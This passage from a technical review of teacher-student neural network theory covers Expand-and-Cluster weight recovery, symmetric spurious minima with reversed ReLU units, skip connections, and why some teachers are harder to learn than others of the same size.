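In larger problems, wide students rarely get close enough to zero loss for this. Their copies of the teacher's units are only approximate, and it isn't obvious which units are copies. Martinelli and colleagues solved this by comparing several students of the same teacher. Any student with a very low loss needs something close to each teacher unit, so these weight vectors recur in student after student, while the spare units point in different directions each time. Their method, which they call Expand-and-Cluster, has four steps:

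1. Train students of increasing width for a short time to find a width at which the loss consistently gets close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width to the lowest loss that is practical.
3. Group similar input weight vectors from all the students, and turn each group that is large and consistent enough into a single unit.
4. Fine-tune the resulting small network on the teacher's outputs.

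For a teacher with four units, 20 students at ρ = 4 provide 320 input weight vectors. The clustering starts with each vector in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between clusters A and B is the average distance between their members:

ℓ(A, B) = (1/(|A| |B|)) Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, over all i in A and j in B

This produces a tree, and the height at which it is cut determines the number of clusters. Cutting too low splits the copies of one teacher unit across several clusters, while cutting too high groups copies of different teacher units together. The method uses the height that gives the most large clusters. For these teachers, a cluster counted as large if it had at least 0.8 times as many members as there were students, or 16 members for 20 students.

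Some large clusters do not correspond to a teacher unit. Constant units, for example, all have input weights near zero, so their vectors are close together even though they point in unrelated directions. The method therefore discards any cluster in which the median angle between members exceeds a limit, here 7.5°. From each remaining cluster, it takes the vector of the student with the lowest loss. If that student has several copies of the unit, the method averages their input weights and sums their output weights.

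The fine-tuned network is the same size as the teacher, or nearly so. Training a network of that size from a random start often fails, but fine-tuning starts near a solution. Safran and colleagues proved that, near a solution for an orthonormal ReLU teacher, a same-size student has none of the flat directions that slow down a wider one. If the 150 teachers are similar in this respect, the method uses each width where it works best, with a wide student to get near the solution and a narrow one to finish.

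With students at ρ = 4, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, or 79%, to an RMSE of at most 10⁻¹⁴. For 111 of them, it also found the exact number of units. The other seven networks had up to four extra units, which were easy to recognize as zero or constant units. The method recovered 28 of the 30 teachers with d = 8. It also recovered the r = d = 4 teacher on which all 20 same-size students had failed, and a width factor of 2 was enough for that teacher.

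The 79% is the share of teachers recovered, not the success rate of individual starting points. Each recovery combines 10 or 20 students and can succeed even when none of them has reached zero loss. A successful recovery is stronger evidence than the students' own losses that wide students find the right weight vectors, because a student that merely approximated the teacher with unrelated units would not share its vectors with the others. The 32 failures are less informative, because their students may have been trapped or not finished training, or the clustering may have missed a unit.

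The method also worked on two deeper teachers, one with hidden layers of four and two units and one with hidden layers of eight, four and two units. Using students at ρ = 8, it recovered the first teacher with one extra unit and the second with two, both with a loss below 10⁻¹⁰. Direct training with the correct layer sizes never reached a loss below 10⁻² in ten attempts.

### Teachers trained on images

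The synthetic teachers have at most eight hidden units per layer. To test the method on larger networks, Martinelli and colleagues trained teachers to classify images, then trained students at ρ = 4 to reproduce the teachers' outputs. The largest of these teachers had 256 hidden units and classified the 784-pixel handwritten digits of MNIST. With the activation function g, the recovered network had 258 hidden units, and its input weight vectors differed from the teacher's by about 1° on average.

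Its RMSE was 0.0015, however, which is tiny for practical purposes but far above the 10⁻¹⁴ of the synthetic experiments. How closely the networks matched their teachers in size also varied. A ReLU teacher with 64 units trained on MNIST led to a network with about 72 units, and one trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs, led to a network with about 123. Same-size students of the MNIST teachers generally got stuck at a high loss, and their weights did not align with the teachers' weights, except when the activation function was tanh.

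Martinelli and colleagues also compared their method with three established ways of shrinking a trained network, using an MNIST teacher with 128 tanh units. None reached both a low loss and the teacher's size. Two of them prune individual weights and rarely removed all of a unit's weights. The third removes entire units, but gradually during training. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that this brings back the local minima that the extra width had helped to avoid.

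With image data, students can fail to recover the teacher even when training succeeds. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an MNIST teacher with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 weights. Students trained on the 60,000 training images reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ on those images, but about 5 on pictures of clothing. The recovered weight vectors bore little resemblance to the teacher's. The 60,000 images were too few to determine the teacher's function, so the students could fit its outputs on those images without learning the function.

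Beiser and colleagues solved the problem by adding two noisy copies of each image, one with only positive noise and one with only negative noise, which move a hidden unit's weighted sum much further than noise with an average of zero. Zero-average noise did not work because it mostly cancels out when the unit adds up 784 pixels, so the unit's response hardly changes. With the resulting 180,000 inputs, the method recovered all 512 weight vectors almost exactly.

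## What the local minima look like and which survive extra width, 2019 to 2026

When Safran and Shamir's same-size students got stuck on an orthonormal ReLU teacher, their weights formed simple patterns, as Arjevani and Field (2019) noticed in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*. Later work used these patterns to calculate the minima directly, explain what holds them in place and predict which ones disappear in a wider student.

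### Traps keep most of the solution's symmetry

With the r teacher vectors as coordinate axes, the student can be written as a matrix with one row for each student unit and one column for each teacher unit. Each entry is the overlap between the two. An exact match is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reordering the rows only reorders the student units, and reordering the columns only relabels the inputs, so neither changes the loss. Reordering the rows and columns in the same way leaves the identity matrix unchanged. For r = 6, there are 6! = 720 such reorderings.

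The trap that Safran and Shamir found at r = 6 has 36 entries but only five different numbers:

```
a  b  b  b  b  c
b  a  b  b  b  c
b  b  a  b  b  c
b  b  b  a  b  c
b  b  b  b  a  c
e  e  e  e  e  f
```

Reordering the first five rows and the first five columns in the same way leaves this matrix unchanged, so it keeps 120 of the 720 symmetries. Other local minima divide the units into groups of other sizes, such as 18 and 2, and reordering the units within a group again changes nothing. Arjevani and Field call this least symmetry breaking because these minima lose little of the solution's symmetry.

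To test how general the pattern is, Arjevani and Field trained 100 students with stochastic gradient descent in each of several settings, mostly with 20 units and 20 inputs. With the standard teacher, every end point had a block pattern. When they doubled the length of half the teacher vectors, the blocks changed to match the teacher's smaller symmetry. The patterns also appeared with softplus units and with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They faded as the inputs shifted toward the range from 0 to 2, and in deeper networks they appeared only in the lower layers. Arjevani and Field had no proof that minima must be symmetric, and there is still no general proof for the orthonormal case.

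The patterns are useful even without that proof. At a matrix with this block pattern, the gradient has the same pattern, so if the loss is stationary in the five numbers, it is stationary in all 36 entries. There are five unknowns for any r, and r enters the equations only as a coefficient, so the equations can be solved even when r is not a whole number.

Arjevani and Field (2021) followed the solutions in this way in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They found that the critical point with one odd unit is a saddle at r = 3 and becomes a minimum at r ≈ 5.71, which explains why Safran and Shamir found spurious minima from six units upward but none at five.

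### One unit points the wrong way and the others compensate

For large r, the five numbers approach simple values:

- a ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0, so r − 1 student units nearly match their teachers.
- f ≈ −1 + 5.36/r, so the last student unit points away from its teacher.
- c ≈ 2/r, so each matching unit leans slightly toward the teacher that the last unit misses.
- e ≈ 4/(πr), so the reversed unit leans slightly toward all the other teachers.

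To see why a student with a reversed unit can be stable, split ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The first part is the same for z and −z, and the second is linear. For Gaussian inputs, the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss splits as well. With all output weights equal to 1, Zimmermann and colleagues write it as

L = L_abs + ⅛ ‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σₙ vₙ‖²

where L_abs is the loss that the same weight vectors would have with the activation |z|/2. The second term depends only on the sum of the student's vectors and the sum of the teacher's.

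Suppose one student unit equals −v instead of v and all the others match exactly. Then L_abs is zero, because |−z| = |z|. The only error is in the linear part, where the student's sum is off by 2v, so the loss is ⅛ · 4 = ½.

The other units can correct this error without the reversed unit turning around. If each of them adds about (2/r)v to its own vector, the sums match again. The cost is a small error in L_abs. Each unit's contribution changes by about (1/r)(v·x), with a sign that depends on the input. Positive and negative changes mostly cancel, so the r changes add up to a typical size of only 1/√r, and the loss falls from ½ to about 1/(2r). The slight lean of the reversed unit lowers it further, to the value that Arjevani and Field derived:

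L ≈ (½ − 2/π²)/r ≈ 0.297/r

There is now little to gain from turning the reversed unit around. To turn, it would have to shrink to zero or become perpendicular to its teacher, and either way the output would lose the |v·x|/2 that the unit now supplies correctly. The other units would also have to undo their lean at the same time. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, by Huang and colleagues, describes the same compensation, in which the aligned units adjust until the gradient on the reversed one is zero.

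The loss formula is rough for small r. At r = 6 it gives 0.050, about twice the loss of the minimum that Safran and Shamir verified. To the same order, the loss with two reversed units is exactly twice the loss with one, and with three it is three times as large.

Students can also have nearly all their units reversed. If all of them are, each student vector is close to the mirror image of its teacher vector across the teachers' average direction, and the sums again match. But each student vector then has a component along every other teacher vector, so the errors no longer become negligible as r grows, and the loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.182. Arjevani and Field report that training from standard random starts more often reaches the minima with few reversed units, but they could not explain why.

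Experiments with other activation functions fit this account. Huang and colleagues also found reversed units with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but not with the S-shaped erf. For erf, reversing the input only reverses the sign of the output, so a reversed unit matches no part of its teacher's output.

Arjevani and Field proved that the Hessian eigenvalues at these local minima and at the exact solution agree up to terms of order 1/√r. For large r, the curvature of the loss therefore cannot be used to tell whether a student has reached the exact solution or one of these minima.

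### Eleven equations for a whole family

Huang and colleagues group the minima into families by the number k of reversed student units. They work with the overlaps Q and R that Saad and Solla introduced. For r = m = 17, R has 289 entries and Q has 153 different ones. If the student units are ordered so that the reversed ones come first, the matrices have a block form, shown here for r = 5 and k = 2:

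```
R (student with teacher)      Q (student with student)

a  b  c  c  c                 p  s  u  u  u
b  a  c  c  c                 s  p  u  u  u
e  e  f  g  g                 u  u  q  t  t
e  e  g  f  g                 u  u  t  q  t
e  e  g  g  f                 u  u  t  t  q
```

Here a is the overlap of a reversed unit with its own teacher, so it is negative, and f is the overlap of an aligned unit with its teacher. R then has six unknowns and Q has five, however large r is.

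A minimum requires every overlap to stop changing. For the overlap between student unit i and teacher unit n, the condition is

Σₚ I(wᵢ, vₙ, vₚ) − Σⱼ I(wᵢ, vₙ, wⱼ) = 0

where the first sum is over the teacher units and the second over the student units. I(w, u, v) is the average of (u·x) ReLU(v·x) over all inputs, counting only those that activate the unit w. For Gaussian inputs, if θ is the angle between w and v,

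I(w, u, v) = (1/2π) [(π − θ)(u·v) + sin θ (w·u) ‖v‖/‖w‖]

The conditions for Q are similar. The block form makes most of the terms in each sum over the 17 teachers equal, where otherwise all 17 would differ. For a reversed unit, the sum has one term for its own teacher, one that occurs k − 1 times for the other reversed units' teachers, and one that occurs r − k times for the rest. This leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, which Huang and colleagues solved with Newton's method for each k. Substituting the solutions into the loss gives one loss level per family.

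These 11 unknowns can be reduced to six. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that at every local minimum with non-negative output weights, each contributing student vector lies in the space spanned by the teacher vectors. If the teacher vectors are orthonormal, then Q = RRᵀ, so the six numbers in R determine Q. The same six numbers appear in Arjevani and Field's matrices.

The block form is an assumption suggested by the end points of simulations, so solving the equations cannot rule out minima with other patterns. Simulations support the assumption, since the final losses in 10,000 runs clustered closely around the calculated levels. With random teachers in 784, 392 and 196 input dimensions, the clusters widened as the dimension fell but stayed centered on the same levels.

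### How many runs end in each family

The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 units, according to Huang and colleagues.

| Reversed units | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

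The last row is the remainder, which consists of families with more reversed units, unfinished runs or both. Huang and colleagues show examples with five and six reversed units at m = 18.

The same-size column is close to what we would expect if each of the 17 units had an independent 11.3% chance of ending up reversed, which would give shares of 13%, 28%, 29%, 18% and 8% for zero to four reversed units. This does not prove that the units reverse independently, but it shows why large teachers are so hard for same-size students, because all 17 units rarely end up the right way round even if each one has a good chance of doing so.

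Traps also far outnumber solutions. For every exact solution, Arjevani and Field count r minima with one reversed unit and r(r − 1)/2 with two, which is 17 and 136 for r = 17. Dividing the shares in the table by these numbers shows that each solution attracts about eight times as many starts as each minimum with one reversed unit, and about 60 times as many as each minimum with two. Same-size students therefore usually fail because there are so many traps, even though each solution has a larger basin of attraction than any single trap.

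### What one or two extra units remove

With one extra unit, no run ended with exactly one reversed unit, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of that kind in their equations. Minima with two or more reversed units remained, and the share of runs ending with four reversed units rose from 7.55% to 8.99%. With two extra units, only 36 of the 10,000 runs still ended with two or three reversed units. At that rate, Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs at these widths would have included about four failures, but they saw none.

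Every unit in a trap that survives extra width has to contribute to the output, so the traps at m = 18 are not same-size traps with an inactive unit added. When Huang and colleagues put a same-size trap into a wider student and disturbed the weights slightly, the student moved away from the trap, while a same-size student returned to it. A theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues supports this for students with trainable output weights of either sign. In three or more input dimensions, a local minimum of such a student where some unit has output weight zero must match the teacher exactly.

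Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calculated how extra units affect particular symmetric families of minima. One of their results seems to contradict the table. For the pattern in which the student matches r − 1 teacher units in the same way and treats one differently, they found minima in same-size students when r is at least 6, and in students with one extra unit when r is at least 8, but none in students with two extra units.

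The two papers may be describing different minima. Arjevani and Field sort minima by symmetry, while Huang and colleagues sort them by the number of reversed units. In a student with an extra unit, two units can share the odd teacher unit, so the symmetry does not imply that exactly one of them is reversed. Safran and Shamir's runs with one extra unit also suggest two types of minimum, because the average loss at the minima jumped between r = 12 and r = 13, just as failures became more common.

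A trap that has become a saddle can still delay training. Arjevani and Field's clearest example is the family with all units reversed, which one extra unit turns into saddles. For large r, the new negative curvature approaches

¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

A small deviation from such a saddle takes about 90 units of time to double, compared with 1.2 at the saddle between two perpendicular teachers.

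### Conflicting success rates and other optimizers

Huang and colleagues also compared four training methods on the same teacher, again with 10,000 starts each. Plain gradient descent had different success rates in this comparison than in their first set of results.

| Method | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Output weights trained too | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
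| Student vectors of fixed length | 14.12% | 58.35% | Did not converge |
| Orthonormal student vectors | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |

For gradient descent at m = 18, the family table gives 59.29% and this one gives 64.18%. An appendix gives a third figure, 57.50%, with another 5.62% of runs at neither kind of minimum. At m = 19 the gap is much larger, 99.63% against 77.50%. Huang and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are too large to be chance because the sampling error with 10,000 runs is about one percentage point.

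The figures for m = 17 agree, so the discrepancy arises only with extra units. Wider students converge slowly near a solution, so the count is sensitive to the loss threshold and the stopping time. A stricter rule could account for the low figure at m = 19, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also have lowered the figure at m = 18, where the second table has the higher figure.

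At m = 19, the higher figure is more credible. It is close to the result with trained output weights, and none of Safran and Shamir's runs got stuck at these widths. The true rate is less certain at m = 18, where about 77% of Safran and Shamir's students succeeded, a higher share than in any of Huang and colleagues' counts. The two groups may have drawn their starting weights differently.

In the experiments with constrained weights, every student vector must keep length one, so an extra unit cannot shrink to zero and a wider student cannot match the teacher exactly. The 58.35% at m = 18 is therefore the share of runs that came near the lowest loss the constraint allows, about 0.1, rather than zero. At m = 19, even the best runs had a loss of about 0.355.

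Requiring the student vectors to be mutually perpendicular as well prevents the aligned units from tilting toward a teacher vector that the student missed. Without that tilt, the final losses no longer clustered at separate levels, but the students did no better. At m = r = 17, their losses ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, and their vectors showed no clear relation to the teacher's. With two units, the same method found the solution. Huang and colleagues suspect that larger students need to pass through states with overlapping units, which this constraint forbids.

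### A trap that exists at every width

In the orthonormal experiments, two extra units were almost always enough to avoid bad local minima. But no number of extra units removes them for the three-unit teacher that Zimmermann and colleagues constructed in two input dimensions. That teacher's output weights are all 1, and its input weight vectors have length 1 and lie at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°.

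The same-size student has a spurious minimum very close to the following weights, where each length includes the output weight:

| Student unit | Length | Angle | Opposite of the nearest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 319.9° | 330° |
| 2 | 1.391 | 190.1° | 180° |
| 3 | 0.604 | 65.4° | 60° |

All three student units point almost directly away from a teacher unit, so this is another local minimum with reversed units. The student's vectors sum to (−0.35, −0.34) and the teacher's to (−0.37, −0.37), so the linear parts nearly match. The remaining loss is about 0.004, less than half a percent of the loss of a student that outputs zero.

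Zimmermann and colleagues adapted Safran and Shamir's method to prove that the minimum exists. They took a tiny box around the approximate weights and showed that the loss curves upward in every direction throughout the box, while the gradient at its center is almost zero. The box must therefore contain exactly one minimum. They also showed that the loss at this minimum is positive. Each ReLU unit produces a crease where its weighted sum is zero, and the first teacher unit has a crease where no student in the box has one, so no student in the box can match the teacher exactly.

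Splitting the third unit into copies with the same direction gives a minimum in a wider student, because moving the copies apart raises the loss. This differs from the local minima that Safran and colleagues tested with orthonormal teachers, where splitting any unit would have produced a saddle. With only two inputs, the copies can turn in just one plane, so it is enough to check the curvature of the loss for a small extra unit as its angle changes. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this curvature is positive. If the copies turn slightly apart, merging them again at their average angle can only lower the loss. The merged student is near a minimum of the three-unit network, so its loss is no lower than at that minimum. The split student is therefore at a minimum for any number of copies.

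With two inputs and positive output weights, the student's units have at most 2r different directions at any critical point, where r is the number of teacher units. So a student with 1,000 units that is stuck on this three-unit teacher uses at most six directions.

### How a linear skip connection removes the trap

A linear skip connection adds a trainable linear function of the inputs, b·x, directly to the student's output. This changes only the second term in the split of the loss above. The student can correct any mismatch in the linear part by adjusting b, whatever its hidden units do, so only L_abs remains to be minimized.

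This removes the reason for compensation. Suppose again that one unit equals −v and all the others match. Setting b = v gives

ReLU(−v·x) + v·x = ReLU(v·x)

so the student is already at zero loss, and no other unit has to lean. Each solution of the original problem becomes 2^r solutions, one for each choice of which units to reverse.

Correct handling of reversed units does not by itself exclude other traps. For teachers with positive output weights and all input weight vectors in one plane, Zimmermann and colleagues ruled these out as well, even if the teacher has a linear term of its own. The proof assumes a spurious minimum with m ≥ r and non-negative student output weights, and derives a contradiction:

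1. If some student unit contributes nothing, the student must already match the teacher. Otherwise all its vectors lie in the teachers' plane.
2. For the activation |z|/2, opposite vectors are equivalent, so each unit corresponds to a line through the origin. At a spurious minimum, there must be a teacher line between any two neighboring student lines.
3. If two student units share a line, turning them apart lowers the loss. All m student lines must therefore be different, and by the second step there cannot be more of them than teacher lines. This rules out m > r.
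4. For m = r, student and teacher lines alternate. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a direction in which the loss curves downward in every such case.

The last step relies on a long trigonometric inequality that was found with the help of AI and checked in Lean. The researchers could not produce a readable proof of it. The inequality is needed only for same-size students, because the counting argument is enough for wider ones.

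The theorem does not cover orthonormal teachers with three or more units, because their vectors do not lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without this restriction, but their argument depends on the order of lines around a circle, which has no counterpart in higher dimensions. So no one has yet proved that a skip connection removes the traps in the 17-unit experiments. The theorem also describes only the loss landscape, so it does not show that gradient descent converges, or how fast.

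### Why infinite width can still succeed

Chizat and Bach's guarantee for infinitely wide students is about where training ends when the starting units cover all directions. The trap that Zimmermann and colleagues found exists at every finite width, but it does not contradict this guarantee because the student's units there have only three directions, no matter how many units there are.

A short calculation shows why the directions matter. For a vector u of length one, let

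F(u) = E[(f(x) − g(x)) ReLU(u·x)]

This is the rate at which the loss changes when a small unit with direction u is added to the student. At a critical point, F is zero for the direction of every contributing student unit. Expanding the squared error then leaves only the teacher's terms:

L = −½ Σₙ F(vₙ)

If the loss is positive, F must be negative for at least one teacher vector, and adding a small unit that points along that vector would lower the loss. The student stays stuck only because none of its units points in such a direction, and adding more copies of the third unit does not change that. An initialization that covers all directions always includes a unit that does.

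This suggests that, among finite students, wider ones should reach the trap less often from random starts, because they are more likely to have a unit that starts in a useful direction. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure success rates for their teacher, so how quickly the risk falls with width is unknown.

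## Why teachers of the same size differ in difficulty, 2025 to 2026

Same-size students easily matched some of the 150 synthetic teachers but almost never matched others of the same size (equal r and d). Sandbrink and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference in the teacher's geometry: the directions of its input weight vectors, its biases and the signs of its output weights.

The experiments clearly favor the guess that a teacher is easier to learn when its vectors point in very different directions, because each student unit may then start near a different teacher unit and follow it independently. The opposite guess was that nearly parallel vectors are easier, because the teacher's units then share a strong common signal that the student units could learn before they separate.

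### Three kinds of teacher

Sandbrink and colleagues compared three ways of drawing a teacher, all with input weight vectors of length one or close to it:

- **Maximally dissimilar.** A numerical search spreads the vectors out by minimizing the sum of their squared cosines, and a little noise then breaks exact symmetries. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1. The biases come from −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3.
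- **Standard.** The input weights are independent normal variables and the biases are zero. The output weights are random signs according to the main text, but normal variables according to an appendix.
- **Minimally dissimilar.** All vectors lie within 22.5° of one random direction, and all output weights are +1. The biases are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5.

When r is at most d, the search for dissimilar vectors produces vectors that are perpendicular except for the noise. These teachers resemble the orthonormal teachers in earlier work, but they also have biases and negative output weights.

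### How often students succeeded

Each same-size student was trained on 10,000 standard Gaussian inputs, first with gradient flow for up to two hours of computing time, then with a second-order method for up to two more hours. Few final losses were near the success threshold of 10⁻¹⁸, so its exact value matters little.

The table gives the success rates for four hidden units and two inputs. Student and teacher always had the same activation function.

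| Activation | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| Softplus | 80% | 30% | 9% |
| Tanh | 82% | 67% | 38% |

The order was the same in 17 of the 21 tested combinations of width, dimension and activation function. In each of the other four, the success rate among completed runs was either at least 94% for every kind of teacher or at most about 10% for every kind, so the rates could not differ much.

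The percentages are less precise than the number of runs suggests. Sandbrink and colleagues describe ten teachers of each kind with 50 starts each, which makes 500 runs, but their results list 1,500. They also ran the setting in the table twice, and the success counts differed by at most five. With independent random starts, the counts would typically differ by 20 or more, so the second set probably reused most of the first set's starts. The percentages also come from only ten teachers of each kind, and teachers of the same kind vary in difficulty.

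### Units that leave the data

The output of a ReLU unit with a bias has a kink where w·x + b = 0, at a signed distance from the origin of

k = −b/‖w‖

measured along w. Training moves the kink, and it can move past the last data point. Among 10,000 Gaussian inputs, the largest value along any given direction is typically about 3.9, so a kink much farther out than that has all the data on one side.

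The result is an off-bound unit like those in the wide students of the 150 teachers. If the kink lies beyond the data in the direction of w, the unit is dead. It is never active, so it has no gradient and cannot change again. If the kink lies beyond the data on the opposite side, the unit is always active and therefore linear, but it still has a gradient, and its kink can move back into the range of the data under some conditions.

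To find them, let e = f(x) − g(x) be the student's error and u = w/‖w‖ the unit's direction. Since the unit is always active, gradient flow gives

db/dt = −a E[e] and d‖w‖/dt = −a E[e (u·x)]

where E is the average over the data. Inserting both into the derivative of k = −b/‖w‖ gives

dk/dt = (a/‖w‖) (E[e] + k E[e (u·x)])

At the edge of the data, k = −R, where R is the largest distance of a data point from the origin. The kink moves back inside if

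a (E[e] − R E[e (u·x)]) > 0

The student's output bias tends to bring E[e] to zero, which leaves the second term. Suppose R = 3 and the student's output rises too slowly along u, with e = −0.5(u·x) and E[(u·x)²] = 1. The left-hand side is then 1.5a, so the sign of a unit's output weight a determines which way its kink moves. A unit with a = 1 returns because its weight vector grows, which pulls the kink toward the origin. If a second unit has the same kink but a = −1, its weight vector shrinks and its kink moves farther out.

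The condition only matters while the linear unit is still adjusting. Once the unit has settled with a nonzero output weight, its gradients are zero, so E[e] = 0 and E[e x] = 0. The remaining error then has no linear part, which is the only part that can change a linear unit. The unit's kink therefore stays outside the data, even if the student would fit the teacher much better with another kink inside.

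Sandbrink and colleagues call these end points out-of-bounds minima. They call a failure an interior minimum if every kink is still within the data. Softplus and tanh units have no kink and are never completely dead, so the ranking for those activation functions must have a more general cause than dead units.

### One unit with a bias

Tian's formula showed that a single ReLU student without a bias reaches zero loss from almost every start. Adding a bias makes the problem considerably harder. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) characterizes the critical points in this case and identifies cases where gradient descent fails and conditions under which it succeeds.

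Sandbrink and colleagues first removed two of the difficulties. They assumed infinite Gaussian data, so that no kink can leave the range of the inputs, and an output weight that always takes its best value for the current w and b. If h is the output of the student's ReLU and h* that of the teacher's, with output weight a*, the best value is

a = a* E[h h*] / E[h²]

Neither h nor h* is ever negative, so this value has the same sign as the teacher's output weight. The remaining loss is proportional to

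1 − E[h h*]² / (E[h²] E[h*²])

Under these assumptions, all the simulated students reached zero loss, but in those that started at a large angle, the kink moved far out before returning. With a finite dataset, such a kink can move past the last data point and stay there.

The group then returned to ordinary gradient flow on finite data. They started students with b = 0, an input weight vector of length 0.1 and an output weight of 0.1 or −0.1, at 20 angles to a teacher with output weight 1. When the student's output weight started positive, like the teacher's, success depended strongly on the starting angle. Students that started at too large an angle turned even farther from the teacher, and their kinks moved outside the data. When the output weight started negative, no student succeeded at any angle, in any of the dimensions from 1 to 16.

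The wrong-sign failures follow from a property of ReLU. Under gradient flow, a² changes at the rate −2a E[e ReLU(z)], where z = w·x + b. The sum ‖w‖² + b² changes at the rate −2a E[e z ReLU′(z)], which is the same because z ReLU′(z) = ReLU(z). Therefore

a² − ‖w‖² − b² = constant

In this experiment the constant is 0.1² − 0.1² − 0 = 0. To change sign, the output weight would have to pass through zero, and because the constant is zero, w and b would have to be zero at the same moment. Near that point all three change in proportion to their own size, so they cannot reach it in finite time, and the output weight keeps its initial sign. If the input weights started larger than the output weight, the constant would be negative and the sign could change.

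### Two units without biases

With two student units, infinite data and output weights that always take their best values, the loss depends only on the two students' directions. Let K be the matrix with entries E[hᵢhⱼ] for the student units' ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂, and let t be the vector with entries E[hᵢ g(x)]. The loss is then

L = ½ (E[g(x)²] − tᵀK⁻¹t)

which is half the squared distance between the teacher's function and the closest combination of the two student units. Without biases and in two dimensions, Cho and Saul's formula gives every term, so it is possible to draw the whole landscape as a map of two angles.

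Sandbrink and colleagues followed students from a grid of starting angles on this map. When the teacher's output weights had the same sign, every student reached zero loss at all 16 teacher angles tested between 11° and 180°. When the signs were opposite, some students got stuck at every teacher angle, with both student units near the same teacher unit. Letting the biases change slowly did not free them. The trapping region shrank as the angle between the teacher vectors grew.

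Solving the formula for perpendicular teacher vectors gives an example of such a trap. The teacher unit with output weight +1 is at 90° and the one with output weight −1 is at 0°. There is a local minimum with the student units at about 124° and 164°, and output weights of about 1.1 and −0.4. Both student units are on the far side of the positive teacher unit from the negative one. The loss there is 0.182. A single student unit at its best angle has a loss of 0.189, so adding the second barely reduces it. By symmetry, there is another trap beside the negative teacher unit.

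The best single student also helps to explain why the two cases differ. With equal signs, its direction is the bisector of the two teacher vectors, and two students that meet there can still separate and turn toward one teacher each. With opposite signs, its direction is 23° beyond one teacher vector, on the side away from the other, so the matched teacher lies between the students that gather there and the unmatched one.

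For equal signs and angles up to 90°, part of this result follows from the theorem of Li and colleagues, who found no spurious minima for two student units with positive output weights. Choosing the best output weights at every moment cannot create a new local minimum, because any local minimum under that choice is also a local minimum when the output weights are free to vary. For the same reason, it cannot remove one, such as the spurious minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found for a three-unit teacher with positive output weights. The absence of spurious minima for same-sign teachers therefore holds for two units but not for larger teachers in general.

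With 10,000 data points, biases and ordinary gradient flow, students got stuck above zero loss slightly more often when the teacher's output weights all had the same sign than when the signs were mixed. With finite data, a unit's kink can move outside the range of the inputs, and an output weight that starts with the wrong sign may take a long time to change sign or never change. A student unit with a negative output weight can match a unit in a mixed-sign teacher but has no counterpart in a teacher whose output weights are all positive.

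The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the success rate depends on the angle between the teacher vectors in these finite-data runs. Its main text reports that more students get trapped at larger angles for opposite signs, but its appendix reports that success rises with the angle. The appendix's account agrees with the infinite-data calculation and with the results for larger teachers.

### Which teachers lead to which traps

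The same division appeared with more units. Students of maximally dissimilar teachers failed less often overall, but they ended at interior minima more often than students of standard and minimally dissimilar teachers. Kinks rarely left the data in students of maximally dissimilar teachers and did so more often in the other students.

The three kinds of teacher differ in directions, signs and biases, so Sandbrink and colleagues tested directions and signs separately. They gave all units of maximally dissimilar teachers the same sign, and gave minimally dissimilar teachers an even mix of signs. Students of both modified teachers succeeded only slightly more often than students of the original minimally dissimilar teachers, so students needed both varied directions and varied signs to do well. Students of same-sign teachers mostly failed because their units moved out of the data, while students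 of mixed-sign teachers mostly ended up in interior minima.

The mix of signs matters because a ReLU student of the teacher's size can reach zero loss only if it ends with the same number of positive and negative output weights as the teacher. The sign of an output weight determines whether the slope rises or falls at the kink. With four units and random starting signs, the chance of starting with the right numbers is 38% for an evenly mixed teacher, 27% for one with random signs and 6% for one with only positive weights. The success rates follow the same ranking, at 65%, 48% and 31%. These figures also mean that at least a quarter of all runs on minimally dissimilar ReLU teachers succeeded after some output weight had changed sign.

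Students matched teachers with exactly parallel hyperplanes more often than teachers with nearly parallel ones. The improvement came entirely from fewer interior minima, because kinks left the data even more often. Parallel units with opposite output signs have several equivalent solutions, so students whose kinks stay inside the data have more ways to match the teacher.

### Initial similarity as a predictor

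If a student succeeds by having each unit near a different teacher unit, it should be possible to predict success from the starting weights. Sandbrink and colleagues measured the initial similarity as

S = max Σₙ aₚ₍ₙ₎ aₙ* (wₚ₍ₙ₎·vₙ)

where aₙ* is the output weight of teacher unit n, p assigns a different student unit to each teacher unit, and the maximum is over all assignments. A pair counts toward S if the two units point in similar directions and have output weights of the same sign. If both the direction and the sign are opposite, the pair counts as zero, because −ReLU(−z) is a different function from ReLU(z).

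For two teacher vectors at an angle θ in the plane, and two student vectors with random directions, the average similarity has a simple form. Ignoring the output weights, it is

(8/π²) sin(θ/2)

which is 0.81 for opposite teacher vectors, 0.57 for perpendicular ones and zero for parallel ones. If the teacher vectors are parallel, swapping the two students makes no difference, so choosing the better assignment gains nothing. If they are far apart, one assignment is usually much better than the other.

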